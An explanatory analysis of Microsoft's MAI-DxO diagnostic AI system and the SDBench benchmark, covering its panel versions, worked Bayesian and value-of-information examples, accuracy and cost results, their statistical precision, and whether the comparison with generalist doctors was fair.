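Nori and colleagues tested five versions of MAI-DxO, which differ in what the panel may do and how much it may spend.

| Version | How it works |
|---|---|
| Instant answer | Gives a diagnosis from the two- or three-sentence opening alone |
| Questions only | Can question the patient but cannot order tests, so each case costs one $300 visit |
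| Budgeted | Sees the estimated price of each test and the total so far, works towards a maximum budget and can cancel orders |
| Unconstrained | Can ask questions and order tests, with no cost tracking or spending limit |
| Ensemble | Runs several unconstrained panels separately, then has another panel choose the final diagnosis |

The instant-answer and questions-only versions are useful mainly for comparison. They show how well the model diagnoses cases without tests, and so how much the tests contribute.

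The unconstrained version still includes Dr. Stewardship, so the panel considers cost even without a running total. In the budgeted version, a language model estimates test prices in a separate request. The panel can then drop an otherwise reasonable test because of its price.

The ensemble, which produced the 85.5% result, runs several panels in parallel and gives their results to a final panel. This helps because a language model can respond differently to the same case each time, so one panel may pursue a disease that another overlooks. Nori and colleagues do not say how many panels they ran.

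The researchers calculated the ensemble's cost by adding up the prices of the tests ordered by all the panels, counting duplicates once. Suppose one panel orders a $50 blood test and a $1,000 scan, and another orders the same blood test and a $2,000 biopsy. The ensemble's tests then cost $3,050, not $3,100. Running the model costs about 15 cents per case, by the preprint's estimate, so nearly all the extra expense comes from tests.

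The calculation is fair as accounting, but the procedure would be awkward in a hospital. The panels investigate separately, so a patient would have to undergo every test that any of them ordered, including some that another panel had already found a reason to avoid.

The ensemble's accuracy also suggests that the panels tend to fail on the same cases. A single unconstrained panel solved 81.9% of the 304 cases. If two such panels made mistakes independently, at least one would be right in about 97% of cases (1 − 0.181² = 0.967). The ensemble solved only 85.5%, so either the panels share many mistakes or the final panel often passes over a correct answer. Shared mistakes would be unsurprising because all the panels run on the same model.

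### The patient who drank hand sanitiser

Nori and colleagues read a variety of cases to find out why the panel and the plain model had reached different diagnoses. In one, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal became intoxicated after drinking hand sanitiser.

Working alone, o3 suspected that an antibiotic was poisoning the patient. It ordered expensive tests, including a brain MRI and an EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity). After spending an estimated $3,431, it gave a wrong diagnosis.

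The patient had fallen ill in hospital, so in the first round MAI-DxO's text for Dr. Hypothesis listed a toxic substance on the ward as a possible cause. Before ordering any tests, the panel asked whether the patient had swallowed hand sanitiser, and the patient admitted it. The system then ordered a test for toxic alcohols, which showed raised acetone. Some sanitisers contain isopropyl alcohol, which the body converts to acetone, so the result supported the patient's account. The system gave the correct diagnosis at a total cost of $795.

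The case shows how the roles are meant to work together. Nori and colleagues write that Dr. Stewardship did not simply reject expensive tests but made the panel consider whether it could get the same information more cheaply, often by asking the patient, which costs little in SDBench.

Two features of the test probably made this success easier. The Gatekeeper gave a clear answer, which a real patient might not have done, and the plain o3 had much less guidance. It was told how to ask questions and order tests, and to request enough to reach a diagnosis. It was not asked for a list of alternatives, and its instructions did not mention cost, which may explain part of its overspending.

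The researchers chose this example to illustrate a pattern. They report that MAI-DxO often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis and revised it, while o3 seemed to keep its initial diagnosis. They give no count of how often each happened.

### How one answer can reverse a ranking

The patient's admission was powerful evidence because it would be very unlikely if the illness had another cause. Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability, gives the exact effect. For each possible diagnosis *H* and a new piece of evidence *E*:

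P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*)

P(*H*) is the prior probability, or how likely the diagnosis was before the new evidence. P(*E* | *H*) is the likelihood, or the probability of the evidence if the diagnosis is correct. P(*E*) is the overall probability of the evidence, and P(*H* | *E*) is the updated probability of the diagnosis.

The example below uses invented numbers and assumes that one of three diagnoses must be correct. The evidence is that the patient admits to drinking hand sanitiser.

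| Diagnosis | Prior probability | Likelihood of an admission | Prior × likelihood | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic toxicity | 60% | 0.01 | 0.006 | 6% |
| Complication of alcohol withdrawal | 30% | 0.01 | 0.003 | 3% |
| Hand sanitiser poisoning | 10% | 0.90 | 0.090 | 91% |

The products add up to 0.099, which is P(*E*). Dividing each product by 0.099 gives the updated probabilities. Hand sanitiser poisoning rises from last place at 10% to first place at about 91%, because an admission is 90 times as likely under that diagnosis as under either of the others.

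A denial would also have been informative, but less so. The likelihood of a denial is 0.99 for antibiotic toxicity, 0.99 for a complication of withdrawal and 0.10 for sanitiser poisoning. The same calculation gives these diagnoses probabilities of about 66%, 33% and 1%, respectively. Poisoning remains possible because the example assumes that one poisoned patient in ten would hide the truth.

The theorem works only with the diagnoses included in the calculation. If a doctor had left out sanitiser poisoning, its prior probability would in effect have been zero, and no amount of evidence could have raised it. The doctor would also have had no particular reason to ask about it. In the real case, updating the probabilities was easy, and MAI-DxO gained its advantage by including toxic exposure among the possible diagnoses.

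### When is a test worth ordering?

A question or test is useful if its result could change what the doctor does. Decision theorists call this benefit the value of information and define it as follows:

value of information = expected value of the best decision after seeing the result − expected value of the best decision now

A test is worth ordering if this value exceeds its cost. The cost should include pain, risk and delay as well as money.

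Suppose a correct diagnosis is worth $10,000, a wrong one is worth nothing, and the doctor has to choose now. With the invented numbers above, the best choice is antibiotic toxicity, which has a 60% chance of being correct and so an expected value of $6,000.

If the doctor first asks about hand sanitiser, there are two possible outcomes:

- The patient admits drinking it, with a probability of 9.9%. The doctor diagnoses sanitiser poisoning, which is correct 90.9% of the time.
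- The patient denies it, with a probability of 90.1%. The doctor diagnoses antibiotic toxicity, which is correct 65.9% of the time.

The overall chance of a correct diagnosis is 0.099 × 0.909 + 0.901 × 0.659 = 0.684. The expected value rises to $6,840, so the question, which costs almost nothing to ask, is worth $840.

Suppose a scan is equally likely to be normal or abnormal. An abnormal result would raise the probability of antibiotic toxicity from 60% to 70%. A normal result would lower it to 50%, still above the next most likely diagnosis, at 37%. The doctor would diagnose antibiotic toxicity either way and be right 60% of the time on average, the same as without the scan. So the scan doesn't help if the doctor has to decide straight after it, even if it seems to reveal a lot about the patient.

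The scan might still be worthwhile if its result affected which test came next. To account for this, a doctor or program would have to consider whole sequences of tests, and the number of sequences grows quickly. With 20 available tests, there are about 1.9 million possible sequences of five different tests. A common shortcut is to value each test as if it were the last.

According to Nori and colleagues, plain o3 seemed to order tests that were reasonable for the diseases it was considering, rather than those that would reduce uncertainty most for the money. The researchers tried to correct this by instructing Dr. Test-Chooser to pick tests that separate the leading diseases.

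This is close to the value of information, but not the same. A test that separates two diseases reduces uncertainty, but the patient may gain nothing from it if both have the same treatment. The difference hardly matters on SDBench, because participants score points for naming the disease. On a hospital ward, a system that always tried to separate the leading diseases would sometimes order tests that had no effect on the patient's care.

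### Earlier programs that did the arithmetic

Anthony Gorry and Octo Barnett wrote the 1968 program for kidney disease, the earliest that Nori and colleagues cite. In 1984, Eric Horvitz, David Heckerman and others described Pathfinder, a system for pathology, the study of diseased tissue. Heckerman and Horvitz published more work on it in 1992, and Horvitz later co-wrote a paper on urgent decisions in trauma care.

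These systems are normative, meaning that they follow the rules a rational decision-maker should use. They use Bayes' theorem to update a set of probabilities after each finding, and decision theory to determine whether another test is worthwhile, given how good or bad each outcome would be. Someone who disagrees with the program's advice can trace it back to particular numbers and change them.

These systems did not spread, largely because the numbers were hard to get. A program that covers 50 diseases and 200 possible findings needs 10,000 likelihoods, one for each pair. Even that is enough only if, among patients with the same disease, having one finding doesn't change the chance of having another. Often it does. For example, a patient with a high fever is more likely to have a fast pulse, whatever the infection. A program would need 1,023 probabilities for each disease to describe every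 combination of just ten yes-or-no findings.

Entering the numbers by hand was manageable for a narrow field such as kidney disease. The NEJM cases can end in almost any diagnosis, so a similar system would need a much larger table.

A language model can start on a case from any branch of medicine without an expert entering any probabilities. But doctors can't look up the associations it has learned in a table, and its conclusions are not guaranteed to follow from them.

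### What the system calculates and what it imitates

Nori and colleagues write that Dr. Hypothesis updates its probabilities "in a Bayesian manner". This describes what the model is supposed to do. The preprint mentions no table of likelihoods and no program that applies Bayes' theorem. In the June 2025 transcript, the diseases appear in order but without percentages, so readers cannot check the updating even for that case.

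The model may still approximate Bayesian reasoning. It correctly moved IgG4-related disease down its ranking after the normal blood test. But a correct change in ranking is much weaker evidence of Bayesian reasoning than correct probabilities would be. In the invented example, a model that raised the probability of sanitiser poisoning to 50% instead of 91% would still rank it first.

The model also judges the value of the information a test would provide. It writes that a test is cheap and decisive, but the preprint describes no calculation of how likely each result is or how much a better decision would be worth. When Dr. Stewardship vetoes a test because it would reveal little, that is also the model's judgement.

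Other parts of MAI-DxO do not depend on the model's ability to imitate an expert. The orchestrator runs the ensemble's panels separately, withholds tests from the questions-only version and asks for confirmation before it accepts a diagnosis. In the budgeted version, the panel also receives cost estimates. These come from a language model too, but through a separate request, so the panel does not have to produce them in the middle of its discussion.

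The distinction matters most for the threshold at which the system stops. If the panel judges its certainty by a percentage that the model has written, the threshold is useful only if such percentages are accurate. Researchers can test this by taking all the diagnoses to which a model gave, say, 80% and counting how many were correct. If the model is well calibrated, about 80% will be. Nori and colleagues do not report this check. Their accuracy figures show how often the system was right, but not whether it could distinguish its reliable answers from its doubtful ones, which a doctor using it would need to know.

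It is also unclear how much the five roles contribute. The versions of MAI-DxO differ in what the panel may do and how much it may spend, but Nori and colleagues don't report testing one with a role removed. A single set of instructions without roles, telling o3 to list alternatives, look for contradictory evidence and watch the cost, might work just as well. The results support the instructions as a whole, but they don't show that the model has to imitate five doctors.

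### The system in the *Science* paper

The *Science* paper appears to have kept this design. In *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), the Chinese outlet Zimubang reports that one model still plays the same five roles, ranks three diseases and orders up to three tests per round. The budgeted version remains too, and it still estimates prices, keeps a running total and can cancel tests. Microsoft also tried MAI-DxO with models from Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek. ITHome reports that GPT-5 (the new base model) and the later GPT-5.5 did best.

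The paper includes a new example of anchoring. In Zimubang's account, a patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and missing teeth. Working alone, GPT-5 focused on nerve problems and ordered several tests. Its final explanation combined multiple factors and missed the cause.

MAI-DxO linked the patient's bleeding gums and lost teeth to a diet with little fruit and to earlier gastric bypass surgery, which can reduce the absorption of nutrients. It proposed scurvy, a severe lack of vitamin C, and a blood test confirmed it. As in the hand sanitiser case, the decisive step was proposing the right cause, and one inexpensive kind of evidence was then enough to support it.

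This suggests that a stronger base model does not solve the problem the panel was designed to address, although it is again a single example that the researchers chose. Outsiders can test only part of the comparison, because the project page by Nori and colleagues links to the code and instructions for a language model alone, which runs on GPT-5 by default, but not to those for the MAI-DxO panel.

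## How accurate was each version of the system, and at what cost?

In the 2025 preprint, the three main versions of MAI-DxO solved between 79.9% and 85.5% of the NEJM cases at an estimated $2,396 to $7,184 per case, and the most accurate version was the most expensive. Most of the lead over doctors came from o3, the base model. The panel of imaginary doctors raised o3's accuracy only a little but greatly reduced the cost of testing.

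### The results in the preprint

The costs below are SDBench's estimates for visits and tests. The numbers of cases follow from the percentages.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Cases solved | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors (56 held-out cases only) | 19.9% | see note below | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | 150 of 304 | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | 239 of 304 | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, budgeted | 79.9% | 243 of 304 | $2,396 |
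| MAI-DxO on o3, unconstrained | 81.9% | 249 of 304 | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, ensemble | 85.5% | 260 of 304 | $7,184 |

Note: the 21 doctors gave 764 diagnoses between them, because several doctors attempted each case.

GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model without special training in reasoning, received the same short instruction as o3. It was still more accurate than the best doctor, who solved 41% of the cases, and it spent less.

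Among the models that worked without a panel, accuracy tended to rise with spending. Those that ordered few tests solved 30% to 50% of the cases, and those that spent $4,000 to $7,900 solved 70% to 79%. Nori and colleagues call the weaker models' low spending a false economy. These models considered few diseases, so they never ordered the tests that would have confirmed or excluded the others. Doctors who spent more also tended to be right more often, though they varied more. One exception to the pattern was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was more accurate than two Claude 4 models from Anthropic and cost less.

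The budgeted version scored 79.9% under one of several spending limits. Tighter limits saved more money but progressively lowered accuracy. If the researchers highlighted the 79.9% result because it was good, it probably slightly overstates the system's accuracy at that limit.

### How precise are the percentages?

A score on 304 cases is an estimate of how the system would do on similar cases from the same series. For a share *p* of *n* cases, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

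1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.855 and *n* = 304, the margin of error is 0.040, so the ensemble's true accuracy on such cases is probably between about 81.5% and 89.5%. The margins for the other two versions are slightly wider, and all three ranges overlap.

The gap of more than 60 points between the system and the doctors is too large to be due to chance, but the small differences between versions could be. The budgeted version solved only four more cases than o3 alone, and the unconstrained version solved only six more than the budgeted one.

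Two versions may differ in accuracy even if their ranges overlap. Both worked on the same 304 cases, so researchers can compare them case by case, which can reveal smaller differences than comparing their totals.

### How much came from the model, and how much from the panel?

The ensemble beat the doctors by 65.6 percentage points. o3 with its short instruction and no panel beat them by 58.7 points, about nine-tenths of that lead. Adding one panel added 3.3 points, and running several panels added the remaining 3.6.

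The 3.3 points may be luck. Nori and colleagues checked the gains with a paired permutation test, which works as follows:

1. For each case, record whether the model was right alone and whether it was right with the panel.
2. Swap the two results in a random selection of cases, as if the panel made no difference.
3. Calculate the panel's gain again from the shuffled results.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the shuffled gain is at least as large as the real one.

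Whether chance could explain the panel's lead depends only on the cases where the panel and o3 alone got different results. Suppose the panel solved 30 cases that o3 alone missed, and missed 20 that o3 alone solved. These counts are invented, but the difference of ten matches the real results. If the panel made no difference, it would still solve at least 30 of those 50 cases about 10% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance. If they had differed on only 20 cases and the panel had solved 15, a net gain of at least ten would arise by chance only 2% of the time.

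With one panel running on o3, the gain in accuracy over o3 alone was not statistically significant, but the reduction in cost was. The unconstrained version cost $3,115 (40%) less per case than o3 alone, and the budgeted version cost 69% less.

These savings may be partly due to the short instruction, which did not mention cost. Adding one sentence asking o3 to avoid unnecessary tests might have achieved some of them, but the preprint does not report that experiment.

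The ensemble's 6.9-point gain over o3 alone was statistically significant, but it doesn't separate the effect of the panel from the effect of repeated attempts. The ensemble had several attempts at each case and o3 alone had one. Running o3 several times without a panel and choosing the best answer might also have raised its accuracy.

MAI-DxO helped weaker models more than stronger ones. It raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on average across models from several companies, and the gain was significant for every model except o3 and o4-mini. Nori and colleagues suggest that its instructions give weaker models a structure they can't supply themselves, for example by having them keep a list of candidate diseases and choose tests systematically. Stronger models already do much of this without the instructions.

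Switching to a better model still helped more than adding the panel. With the same short instruction, o3 solved 29 percentage points more of the cases than GPT-4o. A hospital that cared only about accuracy would therefore do better to start with the strongest available model and use the panel to control testing.

### Was the system both four times as accurate and cheaper?

In the June 2025 announcement, King and Nori claimed a fourfold lead, based on the 85% score, and then wrote that MAI-DxO reached the correct diagnosis "more cost-effectively than physicians". The version that scored 85% cost 2.4 times as much as the doctors, though a reader of the announcement could easily conclude that it was cheaper.

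| | Accuracy relative to doctors | Cost relative to doctors | Spending per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.0 | 1.0 | $14,900 |
| Budgeted | 4.0 | 0.8 | $3,000 |
| Unconstrained | 4.1 | 1.6 | $5,800 |
| Ensemble | 4.3 | 2.4 | $8,400 |

Only the budgeted version was both four times as accurate as the doctors and cheaper. The preprint's abstract reports the 20% cost saving for the version that scored 80%, and gives 85.5% separately as the result when the system is set up for maximum accuracy.

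The word "cost-effectively" is defensible if it refers to spending per correct diagnosis, which is the cost per case divided by the share of cases solved (last column of the table). By that measure even the ensemble did better than the doctors, because the doctors failed to solve four out of five of the cases they spent money on. But the measure leaves out what happens after a wrong diagnosis. A real patient would go on to further appointments, tests and perhaps harmful treatment. A real generalist would also often refer the patient rather than guess.

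The ratios also mix two sets of cases. The closest like-for-like comparison in the preprint is the rerun on the 56 held-out cases with single requests, because the doctors worked on the same cases in the same way. In that rerun MAI-DxO, apparently in its unconstrained version, was correct 83.9% of the time, compared with 20% for the doctors, and spent $3,991 per case, about a third more than they did.

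### The frontier between accuracy and cost

Nori and colleagues present their results as a Pareto frontier. An option is on the frontier if every more accurate option costs more and every cheaper option is less accurate.

GPT-4o was more accurate than the doctors and cost less. The budgeted version of MAI-DxO beat GPT-4o on both accuracy and cost, and all three versions of MAI-DxO beat o3 alone on both. Among those three versions, the more accurate ones cost more.

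The ensemble solves 17 more of the 304 cases than the budgeted version, but it costs $4,788 more per case, including cases that both versions solve. Each additional correct diagnosis therefore costs about $86,000. That could be worth paying for a patient who may have a fatal disease with an effective treatment, but it would be hard to justify if the likely diagnoses all had the same treatment.

The unconstrained version also has no clear advantage over a mix of the budgeted version and the ensemble. A hospital that used the budgeted version for a random half of its cases and the ensemble for the rest would, on average, spend $4,790 per case and solve 82.7% of them. The unconstrained version costs $4,735 per case and solves 81.9%. The difference in accuracy is only two or three cases in 304, so it may be due to chance.

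The frontier applies only to the options, cases and prices in the study. A better prompt for a plain model, or a new model, could change it.

### How far can we trust the prices?

The large differences in cost would probably remain under another health system's prices. The ensemble spent more than twice as much as the doctors, and o3 alone spent more than three times as much as the budgeted version. But the budgeted version spent only $567 less per case than the doctors, a difference small enough for the details of the pricing rules to matter.

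Each visit costs $300, so anyone who alternates between questions and tests pays that charge repeatedly. The doctors asked an average of 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests per case. If they had asked all their questions first, they would have paid for one visit, about a tenth of their total cost. If they had ordered a test after every question, visits would have cost them $1,980, or two-thirds of the total.

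The preprint does not separate the cost of the doctors' visits from the cost of their tests. Two extra visits would cost $600, so the doctors' habit of asking more questions between tests could account for MAI-DxO's whole $567 saving. MAI-DxO could send up to five questions at once, which made it easier to finish questioning before the first test. The saving may therefore partly reflect how SDBench counts visits.

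This means the claim that the system is cheaper than doctors has much weaker support than the claim that it is more accurate, since the accuracy comparison is unaffected.

박 reports that Microsoft decided to open its cost-estimation algorithm to researchers. They may soon be able to apply a British or Indian price list to the same orders, or drop the charge for visits, and see whether the ranking changes.

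### Why did 85.5% become 83%?

The *Science* paper's 83% and the preprint's 85.5% probably describe different versions of the system, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that accuracy fell. The 85.5% came from the ensemble, while the 83% appears to come from a single unconstrained panel running on GPT-5.

*Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, reports that GPT-5 alone solved 78.9% of the NEJM cases and that MAI-DxO without a budget limit added about four percentage points, bringing the total to 83%. The unconstrained version solved 81.9% in the preprint, so by this comparison the system improved by about one point.

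The cheaper version's score moved in the same direction. EconoTimes reports that a cost-optimised version scored 81%, and this seems to correspond to the budgeted version that scored 79.9% in 2025. All these changes are well within the margin of error, so they don't establish a decline or an improvement.

Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, described the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. This time, Microsoft's claim also holds for the cost-optimised version, which was 81% accurate, against 36% for doctors who could use reference works.

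The cost claim is harder to compare with the one from 2025. EconoTimes reports that the cost-optimised version costs less than half as much as comparison systems, and 박 reports that it costs a half to a third as much as existing systems. Neither figure shows that the new version is cheaper than a doctor. EconoTimes also notes that the calculations do not represent savings observed in a hospital.

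### Does the panel still help newer models?

The table shows the results that Сизов gives for three of the base models in the *Science* paper, all on the NEJM cases.

| Base model | Alone | With MAI-DxO | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% | about 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% | about 15 |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% | about 4 |

GPT-5 repeats the pattern of o3. Alone it cost about $8,400 per case, and the panel reduced this by roughly $3,000 while adding little accuracy. (Сизов describes these sums as the cost of running the AI, but they are SDBench's estimates for visits and tests.)

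Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper Google model, gained far more from the panel, but still solved fewer cases with it than GPT-5 did alone. This agrees with the 2025 finding that the choice of model matters more than the panel. Microsoft's researchers told TechCrunch that gains shrink as models approach the maximum score.

GPT-5.5 fits that explanation less well. It came out in April 2026, after GPT-5, but its accuracy without the panel was about seven percentage points lower. With the panel, it had the highest score of the three and cost slightly less than without it. A newer model is unlikely to have less medical knowledge than its predecessor. The short instruction may have suited it badly, for example by leading to a diagnosis too early, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

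If so, a model's score with the short instruction is not a good measure of its ability, and we should be careful about dividing the credit between model and panel. GPT-5 alone beat doctors who had no reference works by about 57 percentage points, and the system using GPT-5 beat them by 61. For GPT-5.5, the figures are about 50 and 65. With a more detailed instruction, the plain model could account for more of the system's lead.

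The panel's benefit also depends on the cases. On the emergency department cases, it made little difference to either GPT-5 or GPT-5.5.

### Other tests of step-by-step diagnosis

Microsoft built both the benchmark and the system, so results from other teams are useful. They show how much scores depend on how researchers set up a test, though they do not repeat Microsoft's experiment.

*AgentClinic*, a benchmark that also uses language models to simulate a consultation, allows the AI doctor up to 20 interactions before it must diagnose. In one version, based on medical exam questions, GPT-4 plays the patient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagnosed 62.1% of these cases correctly, the highest score among 11 models, followed by OpenBioLLM-70B, a model adapted for medicine, at 58.3%. GPT-4 scored 51.6% and Llama 2 70B-chat 4.5%.

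Three doctors averaged 54% under the same rules, plus or minus 28.5 percentage points. That range includes the best model and several much weaker ones, so the result doesn't show whether doctors or the leading models were better. SDBench's comparison, with 21 doctors and 764 diagnoses, is much more informative on this question.

GPT-4o solved 34.2% of the *AgentClinic* cases and 49.3% of the NEJM cases, even though the *AgentClinic* cases come from exam questions, which are usually easier. The limit on interactions may explain part of this. The simulated patient may explain more, since a model playing a patient in conversation can be vaguer than the Gatekeeper, which answers like a medical record. Whatever the cause, percentages from different simulated consultations can't be compared. *AgentClinic* also compares GPT-4's scores when different models play the patient. The same experiment would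 be useful with SDBench's Gatekeeper.

Another approach is to train a model to handle the whole diagnostic process instead of giving instructions to a general-purpose one. *DxDirector* presents DxDirector-7B, a language model trained to start with a patient's vague complaint and direct the consultation through to a diagnosis. The "7B" indicates about seven billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, which is small for a language model. Its developers argue that most medical models need complete information at the start, which leaves doctors with the heavy work of collecting it. They compare their model with medical and general-purpose ones.

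Training has a practical advantage over an orchestrator, because the model can learn from many consultations which questions tend to help. But a specially trained model needs training again when a better base model appears, while an orchestrator can switch to the new model immediately, as MAI-DxO did when it moved from o3 to GPT-5. Microsoft is now pursuing both approaches. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told TechCrunch that the company is training a base model for health care with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, for release in 2027.

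A score for the final diagnosis also says little about which steps a system handles badly. The study of final and differential diagnoses by Rao and colleagues used a measure meant to expose such weaknesses. HealthDay describes it as the normalised area of a polygon that represents accuracy in five areas of clinical reasoning, including differential diagnosis and the choice of tests. If the five accuracies *r*₁ to *r*₅ lie on equally spaced axes, the area as a share of the maximum is:

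(*r*₁*r*₂ + *r*₂*r*₃ + *r*₃*r*₄ + *r*₄*r*₅ + *r*₅*r*₁) / 5

A model that scored 90% in every area would get 0.81 by this formula. If it fell to 30% in one area, its average would be 78%, but its score by the formula would drop to 0.59. SDBench has no equivalent. It measures accuracy and cost at the end of the case, so a system that orders a poor sequence of tests but names the right disease gets full credit for the diagnosis. The poor choice of tests may show up only in the estimated cost.

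## Was the comparison with doctors fair?

In most respects the doctors and the AI system took the same test. The same Gatekeeper answered their requests and the same Judge scored their diagnoses. But the comparison was unfair to the doctors because they worked alone and from memory, and a generalist would normally refer many of the cases to a specialist.

Microsoft has since removed one of these handicaps. In the *Science* paper, doctors who could use textbooks and the internet solved 36% of the NEJM cases, compared with 22% for doctors without them and 83% for the system. Looking things up closed a little under a quarter of the gap. Neither version of the study tested specialists or teams of doctors, so the result applies only to individual generalists.

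### What the doctors did

The 21 generalists in the preprint had a median of 12 years of experience, and the middle half had between 6 and 24 years. Nori and colleagues gave each doctor the 56 held-out cases in a different random order and asked them to complete as many as possible during the study period.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Diagnoses, all doctors together | 764 |
| Average number of cases per doctor | 36 |
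| Average time per case | 11.8 minutes |
| Average number of questions per case | 6.6 |
| Average number of tests per case | 7.2 |
| Average accuracy | 19.9% |
| Accuracy of the best doctor | 41% |

On average, each doctor spent about seven hours on the cases. Together they gave roughly 152 correct diagnoses.

The best doctor's score was probably due partly to luck. Even if all 21 doctors were equally skilled, with a 20% chance of solving each of 36 cases, their scores would vary, with a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 36), or 6.7 percentage points. The highest of 21 such scores would typically be almost two standard deviations above the average, at about 33%. The best doctor's actual score of 41% suggests that the doctors did differ in skill, but that doctor would probably score somewhat lower on a new set of cases.

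The system solved 83.9% of the 56 cases that the doctors attempted, so its lead on those cases was 64 percentage points, compared with 65.6 in the headline figures.

### Why the doctors could not look anything up

The ban on outside help for the doctors drew the most criticism. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors*, a commentary on the BMJ's blog site, that the study withheld textbooks, imaging resources, colleagues and real-time feedback, which they consider core to modern medical practice.

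Nori and colleagues imposed the ban because the published cases are online, and a doctor who typed the main findings into a search engine might have found the article and its answer. Some search engines also show summaries written by AI. A doctor who read one would partly have been reporting a language model's opinion, and the researchers wanted to measure what doctors could do themselves.

The risk that doctors would look up the answers was a good reason to keep them off the open internet, but a weak reason to withhold textbooks. A textbook printed before 2024 cannot contain the outcome of a case published in 2024 or 2025. The researchers could have provided standard reference books, or an online reference without access to the journal, and still kept the answers hidden.

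The preprint describes no search tool for the AI system either, but working without references is a much greater disadvantage for doctors than for a language model. The model's training text covers far more medicine than anyone could read, and the model can draw on information about rare diseases as readily as common ones. Doctors learn medicine on the assumption that they can look up diseases they seldom see.

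Some of the other complaints apply equally to both sides. The doctors received no feedback on their diagnoses, but the system did not learn from one case to the next either. The Gatekeeper described scans in words, so neither the doctors nor the system could examine the images.

The ban was an instruction, and the preprint mentions no monitoring. Any doctor who ignored the ban would probably have scored higher, so cheating could have made the gap look smaller than it was, but not larger.

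### What happened when doctors could use references

The *Science* paper provides the most direct test of this objection. The share of the gap that references closed is:

(36 − 22) / (83 − 22) = 14 / 61 = 23%

Out of every 100 cases, doctors solved 22 without references and 36 with them, while the system solved 83. The critics were right that the ban on references held doctors back, but access to references only narrowed the gap from 61 cases to 47.

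Сизов describes the doctors with references as primary care physicians and general internists who worked individually. Neither 박 nor Reuters gives the number of doctors, the time they had for each case or any restrictions on the websites they could visit. Each of these details affects how much weight the 14 points can bear:

- If different doctors worked with and without references, some of the difference may come from who was in each group.
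- If the doctors could search the whole internet, some may have found the published case or read an AI summary. The 36% would then overstate what ordinary reference works contribute.
- If they had little time, the 36% would understate it.

One likely reason references did not help more is that a textbook is most useful to a doctor who already suspects a disease. A doctor who thinks of Erdheim-Chester disease can look up its typical bone changes and order the right X-rays. Without having heard of it, the doctor has to search by symptoms, and searching for breathlessness and swelling turns up hundreds of more common conditions. In the examples that Microsoft's researchers chose to publish, the system often did better because it proposed the right cause early.

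*Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (Yesil, 2026), a short comment by a doctor who runs a health AI company, calls diagnostic AI tools like this one "sophisticated lookup engines" until trials with patients show otherwise. That is reasonable caution about using them in hospitals, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the test results, because doctors who had actual lookup tools still solved fewer than half as many cases as the system.

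### Time, typing and motivation

The doctors had no time limit, but they worked fast. An average case took 11.8 minutes and involved 13.8 questions and tests, or about 51 seconds each. In that time the doctor had to type the request, read the reply and decide what to do next. On a real ward, a biopsy result can take days to arrive, and the doctor can think about the patient in the meantime.

The instruction to complete as many cases as possible may have encouraged this pace. The preprint mentions no payment or other reward for correct answers, and a wrong diagnosis harmed nobody, so a doctor who was stuck after ten minutes had little reason to spend another half hour on the case. Fatigue may also have affected the doctors over seven hours of unusually difficult work, whereas a language model does not tire.

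We don't know how much accuracy the doctors lost in this way. Those who spent more of the simulated budget tended to be right more often, perhaps because extra effort helped or because more skilled doctors knew which further tests to order. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by offering a bonus for correct diagnoses on a random half of the cases.

The chat window may also have put the doctors at a disadvantage. Doctors normally see and examine their patients, and they notice things they would not have thought to ask about, such as a patient's colour or walk. In SDBench they had to request every finding in writing. This format did not disadvantage the language models, which work in text.

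However, the format also made some things easier for the doctors. They did not have to take a history from a confused patient, and they could order any test and get the result immediately. The rule of one request at a time does not explain the gap either, because the system was just as accurate when it followed that rule.

If unfamiliarity with the chat window was a serious problem, the doctors should have improved with practice. Each doctor worked through the cases in a random order, so the researchers could test this by comparing accuracy on the first ten cases with accuracy on later ones. The preprint does not report this comparison, though the data for it should exist.

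### One doctor against several panels

The headline also compares a doctor's single attempt at a case, working alone, with an ensemble's several attempts. A single panel is a fairer match for a single doctor, and it solved 81.9% of all the cases. That is only slightly below the ensemble's 85.5%, but by the same reasoning, it would be more interesting to compare the ensemble with a group of doctors.

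The preprint's data would allow a comparison between the AI system and the doctors as a group. The doctors gave 764 diagnoses for 56 cases, so on average between 13 and 14 doctors attempted each case. Researchers could take the most common diagnosis for each case as the group's answer and see how often it was correct.

In theory, the gain could be large. Suppose that every doctor has a 20% chance of solving any case, that their successes are independent, and that no two doctors ever make the same mistake. Any diagnosis that at least two doctors share must then be correct. If no two agree, the group picks one answer at random. The results would be:

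| Size of group | At least two doctors correct | Group's answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 20% |
| 5 | 26% | 34% |
| 13 | 77% | 78% |

Real groups would do much worse than this, because both assumptions are too generous. Some of the cases are so obscure that perhaps none of the doctors recognised them, and on others many doctors probably settled on the same plausible but wrong diagnosis. The table shows that the average score of individuals is a poor guide to what the same people could achieve together, even without discussing the case, but it does not show that 13 generalists would match the system.

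### How much do 764 diagnoses tell us?

Carvalho and colleagues also argue that 21 generalists are too few for broad conclusions. The doctors' 764 diagnoses are not independent observations, so the effective sample is smaller.

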